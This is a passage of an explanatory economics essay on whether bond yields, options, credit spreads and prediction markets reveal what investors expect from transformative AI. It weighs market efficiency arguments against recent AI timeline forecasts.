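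DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the essay the primary reason for the selling, while Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it may have been a partial cause. There were other possible causes. Fintool's *A Viral Substack Post Is Tanking the Stock Market* (2026), which an AI agent wrote, mentions renewed uncertainty about tariffs. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* links investors' fears partly to new tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which could threaten software companies regardless of the essay.

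Shares in many of the companies that Citrini named fell sharply, which is some evidence that the essay mattered. But Citrini presumably named them because they looked vulnerable to AI, so news about Claude Code would have hurt them too. A better test would be whether their shares fell more than those of equally vulnerable companies that the essay didn't mention.

The essay presented a scenario, explicitly not as a prediction, and offered no new evidence about what AI could do. If it did cause the fall, investors may have considered the scenario for the first time, or they may have sold because they expected others to sell. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, so professional investors disagreed about how seriously to take the scenario.

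Citrini's essay also reverses the usual interpretation of falling share prices, because in its scenario AI works extremely well and shares crash when people who have lost their jobs stop spending. Investors who sold for that reason had become more confident in AI, whereas those who sold in October 2026 doubted that data centres would pay for themselves. A stock index falls in both cases, and bond yields don't help to distinguish them, because investors buy safe bonds whether they fear a wave of job losses or an ordinary recession.

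### Options and credit spreads

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price before a certain date. Someone who expects an AI boom could buy the right to purchase a stock index at 50% above its current level, which pays off only if the index rises by more than that. Economists can estimate how likely investors think large rises and falls are by comparing the cost of options with many different fixed prices.

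Most options expire too soon to be useful for long-range forecasts. Gormsen and Lazarus wanted a measure of uncertainty over about five years but had to use six-month options, because trading in longer ones is too thin. Like bond prices, option prices also give little weight to outcomes in which people would be rich, so they understate the chance of a boom and overstate the chance of a disaster. Suppose investors see a 20% chance of a boom that would make an extra dollar worth a tenth of its normal value to them. The probability implied by option prices is then

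0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%.

If they instead see a 20% chance of a disaster in which an extra dollar would be worth twice as much as usual, the implied probability is 33%.

Credit spreads have an even stronger bias towards bad news. A lender can't receive more than full repayment, so extraordinary profits make a company's bonds only slightly safer. If lenders expect to lose 60 cents on the dollar after a default, a spread of 1.2 percentage points would cover a 2% annual chance of default, though investors usually want a wider spread to compensate them for the risk. Spreads are useful for detecting doubts about a particular AI company's finances, as when CoreWeave's bonds fell in October, and they are also a good recession warning. Simon Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek found in 2012 that wider spreads tended to come before weaker US growth, mostly because investors had become less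 willing to bear risk. This helps to forecast growth over the next year or so, but not as far ahead as the 2040s.

Credit spreads carry almost no information about extinction risk, because extinction would wipe out corporate and Treasury bonds alike. If investors thought the risk had risen, both yields would rise by about the same amount and the spread would hardly change.

### Betting on AI

Prediction markets appear to offer a more direct answer. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. Kalshi and Polymarket, the best-known exchanges that use real money, have listed contracts on which company will have the top-ranked AI model at the end of a month, whether OpenAI will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a certain date, and how fast US GDP grew in a given quarter.

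Traders have bet millions of dollars on monthly rankings of AI models, but those contracts concern competition between companies, not AI's effect on the economy. GDP contracts usually settle within months. A contract on an AGI announcement depends on what a company chooses to announce, and the announcement could come years before any change in growth, or without one.

Long-dated contracts tend to attract little money, and their prices can be badly wrong even if traders are rational. At a 5% yield, a contract that pays $1 for an event certain to happen in ten years could trade at 61 cents, unless the exchange pays interest. A contract on an impossible event could trade at almost 39 cents, because anyone betting against it would have to put up the other 61 cents and wait ten years to collect the $1. Some exchanges now pay interest on traders' stakes, which reduces the problem, but a contract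 that pays out during an AI boom would still be too cheap, for the same reason as an option on one.

A contract on human extinction can't work. The buyer could never collect, so the contract is worth nothing to them whether the probability is 1% or 90%. Anyone could safely sell it, so the price would stay near zero.

The only practical way to bet on whether AI will end the world is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. This is in effect a loan with a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. If Yudkowsky thought the chance of extinction by then was at least 50%, he would expect to repay, on average, no more than he received. A market for bets like this would in effect be a bond market,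 and prices would also depend on whether borrowers could be trusted to repay.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus avoid these problems because users don't stake money. Metaculus scores users on accuracy and combines their forecasts, so it can cover events decades away without tying up anyone's savings. But nobody can make a large profit by correcting a mistaken forecast, and a user with excellent information can't back it with more money, so a Metaculus median is closer to a survey of interested people than to a market price.

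Wachter and Wachter report that in March 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 2028, compared with about 2060 four years earlier. The middle half of the distribution ran from late 2026 to 2031. These forecasts do not necessarily conflict with the thirty-year real yield of 2.75% in the same month, because they concern what an AI system will be able to do, while the yield depends on how rich people expect to be. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 could reasonably buy a thirty-year bond if they think companies will take decades to reorganise around it, or that most of the gains will go to other people.

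## Whether investors have priced AI correctly

Thirty-year bond traders may be wrong about AI or may never have thought about it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish left that possibility open in 2023 but leaned towards trusting the bond market. Many replies to their essay argue against doing so.

### Attention, averaging and profit

The efficient-market hypothesis, in the form that matters here, holds that a security's price already reflects all public information about it:

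price today = expected value of (discount factor × future payment), given all public information.

As Chow and colleagues explain, the price can still be wrong. It is almost certainly too high or too low, but nobody can tell which from public information, so nobody should expect to profit systematically by trading on it.

Economists can't test this hypothesis on its own. Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that anyone who compares an actual price with a "correct" one is also testing the model used to calculate the correct one. If the thirty-year yield looks too low for someone's AI forecast, investors may have made a mistake, or the Ramsey rule may be the wrong model.

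Three weaker claims are easier to judge:

- Investors pay attention to AI, so enough of the people who trade long bonds have considered what it could do to growth or survival.
- Prices average investors' beliefs, giving more weight to people who commit more money.
- Nobody can reliably profit from disagreeing with the price.

Inferring beliefs about AI from yields assumes that investors are paying attention and that prices average their views. The best-known evidence for efficient markets is that few fund managers beat an index for long. But a price can be badly wrong and still offer no reliable profit if correcting it takes too long or costs too much.

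### Reasons to trust the price

The main reason to expect investors to price AI correctly is the money at stake. Chow and colleagues valued privately held Treasuries at about $17 trillion in early 2023, with an average duration of four years. A rise of three percentage points in yields would cut that value by about 12%, or $2 trillion, with slightly over half of the loss coming from bonds with more than ten years to maturity. A hedge fund that anticipated the rise could make a very large profit by capturing a tiny share of that $2 trillion, in one of the world's most liquid markets.

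Traders can also work things out quickly. After the US announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen 461%, while shares in producers of what the essay calls other radioactive metals had hardly moved. He correctly inferred that the bomb contained lithium, which was secret. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors singled out the company responsible before any official finding.

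These stories are about shares in single companies, and traders who guessed right could profit within months. But a bet on how AI will affect interest rates could take ten years to pay off.

### Betting against long bonds

Chow and colleagues suggest that people who expect transformative AI soon should bet on higher real interest rates. One way is to short LTPZ, a fund of long-dated inflation-linked Treasuries with a duration of about 20 years. The trader borrows shares in the fund, sells them and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. They roughly estimate that a three-percentage-point rise in yields would cut the fund's price by 60%. The actual fall would be closer to 45%, because each further rise in yields takes less off the price.

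An investor who shorts bonds because they expect transformative AI has to forecast other investors as well as AI, because holding the position while waiting is expensive. The short seller pays the lender whatever the bonds earn, plus a fee, and receives only the interest on the cash from the sale. Suppose this costs 1% of the position a year. The investor sees a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years and, if it is coming, a 30% chance that other investors will notice in time for the price to fall by 45%. The chance of collecting is then 15%, and the average gain before costs is just under 7% of the position, less than the 10% it costs to hold it for ten years. If the chance that others notice is 80%, the average gain is 18% and the trade looks good.

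Borrowing makes it risky to wait for yields to rise. A trader with $100,000 of savings and a $300,000 short position loses about $66,000 if yields fall by one percentage point. A fall of slightly less than 1.5 points wipes out the savings, and the broker would demand more cash or close the position well before that. The thirty-year real yield fell by more than 1.5 points between late 2018 and the summer of 2020, so a trader who took this position in 2018 would have lost everything, even though yields are now far higher than they were then.

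The essay also mentions TTT, a fund that aims to gain 3% on any day when long Treasuries lose 1%. By the essay's calculation, the fund would return 162% if yields rose by three points. But the fund resets its position every day, so its return depends on the path prices take. If bonds rise by 10% one day and fall back to their original price the next, the fund loses 30% and then gains about 27%, which leaves the investor down 11%.

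Betting that long-term real interest rates would rise has made money so far. The thirty-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.73% in May 2026, enough to cut the price of a fund with a 20-year duration by about 20%, before holding costs. But inflation, central banks and data-centre borrowing could explain that rise even if no one expected explosive growth. Investors who made this bet because they expected such growth from AI were partly lucky. They could as easily have been right about AI and lost money because of a recession.

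An investor who borrows long-term doesn't need other investors to change their minds. At a real rate of 2.75%, someone who borrows $100,000 for thirty years will owe about $226,000 in today's money. If they see a 50% chance that by then they will be dead, or too rich to care, they may count the debt as only $113,000, which implies a real rate of 0.4%. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists could borrow on this reasoning to fund AI safety work now. But a commenter on *AGI and the EMH*, the forum version of the essay, points out that nobody makes large unsecured loans that fall due in fifteen years or more, because most people who wanted one would default. A mortgage is the nearest substitute, and its interest rate is higher than the rate the Treasury pays.

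### Money that arrives too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the same comments that a trader who foresees extinction has almost no reason to bet on it, because they would die before being paid if they were right and be embarrassed and fired if they were wrong. Traders who foresee a pandemic can collect because everyone eventually sees the pandemic, but nobody would be left to see that extinction had happened. On this view, low yields show only that investors don't expect most people to become convinced of the danger within the next few years.

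*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (2023), by a forum user called Jakob, extends the argument to explosive growth. He imagines a machine that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. Money is worth almost nothing by then, so the last owner gets no benefit from it. Nobody would knowingly buy the machine just before that day, so nobody should buy it earlier either, unless they hope to resell it to someone who overlooks this problem. Investors who expect transformative AI soon will therefore spend a little more and leave bonds alone.

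Their extra spending would hardly affect interest rates. Someone with $2 million to last forty years at zero interest can spend $50,000 a year. If they learn that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years, and γ is 1, their best plan is to spend about $89,000 a year until then and $44,000 a year afterwards if they survive. A million people doing this would reduce world saving by about $39 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of 1%. Jakob thinks tens of millions of people would have to change their saving before rates moved.

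The authors reply that this objection "proves too much", because every trader who spots a mistake depends on other people eventually seeing it, and traders still correct mistakes. They also say that refusing the bet makes sense only for someone who expects AI to take over almost overnight and is very sceptical of efficient markets. That overstates their case, because refusing could also make sense with a slower takeover if investors become convinced only a year or two beforehand, when there is little time left to enjoy the profits.

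A bet on transformative AI and interest rates differs from ordinary bets mainly because it is hard to repeat. A trader who earns 20% a year on many small bets has about six times as much money after ten years, so their opinions count for more in the market and other people copy them. Someone who is right about transformative AI and interest rates may be paid only once, and late. This is a good reason to expect bond prices to reflect such beliefs slowly.

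That reason is much weaker if AI changes the economy for several years before anything dramatic happens. Someone replying to Jakob points out that many investors who expect transformative AI soon have already made money from AI companies' shares, which they prefer because the returns are better. These investors also think that property rights might survive and money might still matter. They have been getting richer, so their views should affect market prices more than in 2023, but they have had little reason to trade thirty-year bonds.

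### Who buys long bonds

Many holders of Treasuries aren't trying to forecast growth. Foreign investors own roughly $9 trillion of them, and much of that belongs to central banks, which hold dollars to manage their exchange rates. The Federal Reserve owns about $4 trillion. Commercial banks need safe assets to satisfy regulators, and pension funds buy long bonds because they have promised to pay pensions in 2050. A pension manager can't stop providing for those payments on the assumption that the pensioners will be dead or very rich by then, and one commenter thought that doing so would be borderline illegal.

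Such buyers wouldn't matter if enough other people traded against them. In January 2023, a commenter who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund wrote that nobody in that business talked about AI causing a massive increase in growth. He added that rates traders rarely look more than a year or two ahead, and that the Fed would cut rates or buy bonds if yields rose too early. Another commenter said nobody at the trading firm Jane Street makes interest-rate bets lasting several years, so an employee with strong views on AI would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars to make one.

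Fund managers' incentives are no better. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* argues that clients reward analysts for choosing better shares, but nobody pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

Chow and colleagues respond that some very large investors do think about advanced AI. Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK, expected it within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise GDP growth to 30–50% a year. Masayoshi Son, who expected superintelligence by 2047, used that forecast to raise $100 billion for the Vision Fund at his company, SoftBank. These examples show that the idea was publicly known, but Wood and Son bought technology companies, which is poor evidence that anyone had priced it into bonds.

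Even if bond prices average everyone's beliefs perfectly, the average is weighted by how much money each investor has, not by expertise. Suppose investors with 5% of the money give explosive growth or extinction an 80% chance within thirty years, and everyone else gives it 1%. The weighted average is about 5%, which would add at most 0.17 percentage points to the thirty-year yield. The better-informed group can have more influence if it borrows to bet more, but margin calls limit how much it can safely borrow.

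The evidence that investors pay attention to AI is stronger now than in 2023. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields move around model releases, and banks routinely discuss what AI means for Treasuries. But an investor can follow AI closely and trade on next quarter's data-centre borrowing without estimating the chance of 30% growth in the 2030s.

### How well bond prices predicted later rates

Bond investors have been poor at making long-range forecasts, even of ordinary interest rates. The table compares forward rates, calculated from the US Treasury's year-end yields, with the five-year yields that followed.

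| End of | Implied five-year yield, five years later | Actual yield | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 5.0% | 1.7% | 3.4 too high |
| 2010 | 4.6% | 1.8% | 2.8 too high |
| 2015 | 2.8% | 0.4% | 2.4 too high |
| 2020 | 1.5% | 3.7% | 2.2 too low |

For years after the 2008 crisis, investors kept wrongly expecting interest rates to return to normal, and economists in surveys made much the same mistake. Part of the gap in the early rows reflects a term premium rather than a forecast. Nobody in 2015 could have known about the pandemic, so the errors also don't prove that investors used public information badly.

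Errors of between two and three and a half percentage points show how little we can learn from a yield about a distant year. An even chance of explosive growth from year ten would add only 2.3 points to the thirty-year yield. Bond prices may contain the best available forecast and still miss an effect of that size.

### The pandemic in early 2020

Critics of the essay often cite the pandemic as a case where amateurs beat the market. A warning about the virus appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 January 2020, and one commenter remembers stocking up on supplies in early February. US shares kept rising and reached a record on 19 February. They then fell by about a third in less than five weeks, and a few people who had bought put options made large profits.

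The delay looks more reasonable given what people knew at the time. According to another comment, 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. In a forecasting tournament in mid-January, only one participant thought the virus was more likely than not to kill 10,000 people. The bond market also moved earlier than the stock market. The ten-year Treasury yield fell from 1.92% at the end of 2019 to 1.51% at the end of January, and to 0.54% by 9 March.

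Investors were therefore a few weeks late at most, which hardly matters for a thirty-year bond. Yudkowsky raises a more damaging problem with the bets themselves by asking readers to imagine knowing about the pandemic in advance and then to guess what would happen to LTPZ, a bond fund. Long-term yields plunged, jumped in mid-March as funds sold Treasuries for cash, fell again when the Fed stepped in, and later rose sharply with inflation. Someone who had foreseen the pandemic perfectly could still have lost money on bonds. Options that paid off if shares became more volatile were a much safer bet, because they only required other people to become frightened soon.

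During the pandemic, daily case counts also forced investors to agree about what was happening. There is no equally clear measure of how progress in AI affects growth or survival.

### Forecasts of AI and the yields they imply

AI forecasters have become much more confident since the spring. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather do research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their group, the AI Futures Project, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research.

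Other forecasts vary widely. The Metaculus median for AGI was about 2028 in March. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an AI researcher put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, before the latest evidence appeared. The Congressional Budget Office projects that AI will add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. In the Wall Street Journal's October survey, no economist expected the ten-year yield to be above 5.63% at the end of 2027. Lifland and his co-authors expect AI to be running AI research by then.

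To compare these forecasts with bond prices, we have to assume how AI would affect growth. The table uses the Ramsey rule with impatience at 1%, normal growth at 2% and γ at 1.

| What investors believe | Rise in 10-year real yield | Rise in 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds 0.1 points to growth | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50% chance of 5% growth from year 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 20% chance of 30% growth from year 3 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
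| 50% chance of 30% growth from year 3 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 50% chance of 30% growth from year 12 | 0 | 2.3 |

The ten-year real yield was 2.95% on 3 December. If investors saw a 50% chance of 30% growth from about 2030, the yield without AI would have to be about −2.7%, far below the lowest monthly average on record. If the theory is roughly right, bond investors don't see that high a chance of such growth. The scenarios in the other rows are all possible. Even a 50% chance of explosive growth from the late 2030s would fit a thirty-year real yield of about 2.7% if the yield without AI were about 0.4%, and the actual thirty-year yield was lower than that in 2021.

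The forecasters may be wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Their dates have also moved in both directions. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. In spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight change in August, less than three months before the large one in November.

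The November forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the figure as 1.9 times the earlier pace, or 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR guesses that AI now causes about 80% of the speed-up. The public version of its report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause. An efficient market reflects only public information, so investors could reasonably give the estimate less weight than someone who has seen that evidence.

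But errors of this size can't explain the gap. If explosive growth started in year five instead of year three, an even chance of it would still add 4.7 percentage points to the ten-year yield. Forecasting errors could explain today's yields only if the forecasters were wrong by a decade or more, or wrong about something other than timing.

Investors may be the ones who are wrong. The hedge-fund trader's account, the incentives of fund managers and the cost of waiting all suggest that bond prices could fail for years to reflect a real chance of explosive growth. On 23 November, two weeks after the AI Futures Project published its forecast, the ten-year nominal yield was 4.92% and had not jumped, as it would have if bond investors had adopted the forecast. The yield would look the same whether they hadn't noticed the forecast or had read it and disagreed.

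The yield may also be a poor measure of what the forecasters predict, because AI could take over AI research many years before it raises economy-wide growth. In the 2026 abstract published by Marginal Revolution, Maresca urges caution in treating long-term yields as a signal of what investors expect from AI.

This last explanation is most convincing for the thirty-year bond, because slow adoption and a low underlying yield could together hide much optimism. It works less well for the ten-year bond if the forecasters also expect explosive growth by 2030. Someone who accepts their dates but expects AI to raise growth only to 5% does not disagree with bond investors, because an even chance of that would add about one percentage point to the ten-year real yield, roughly as much as it rose in the year to December 2026.
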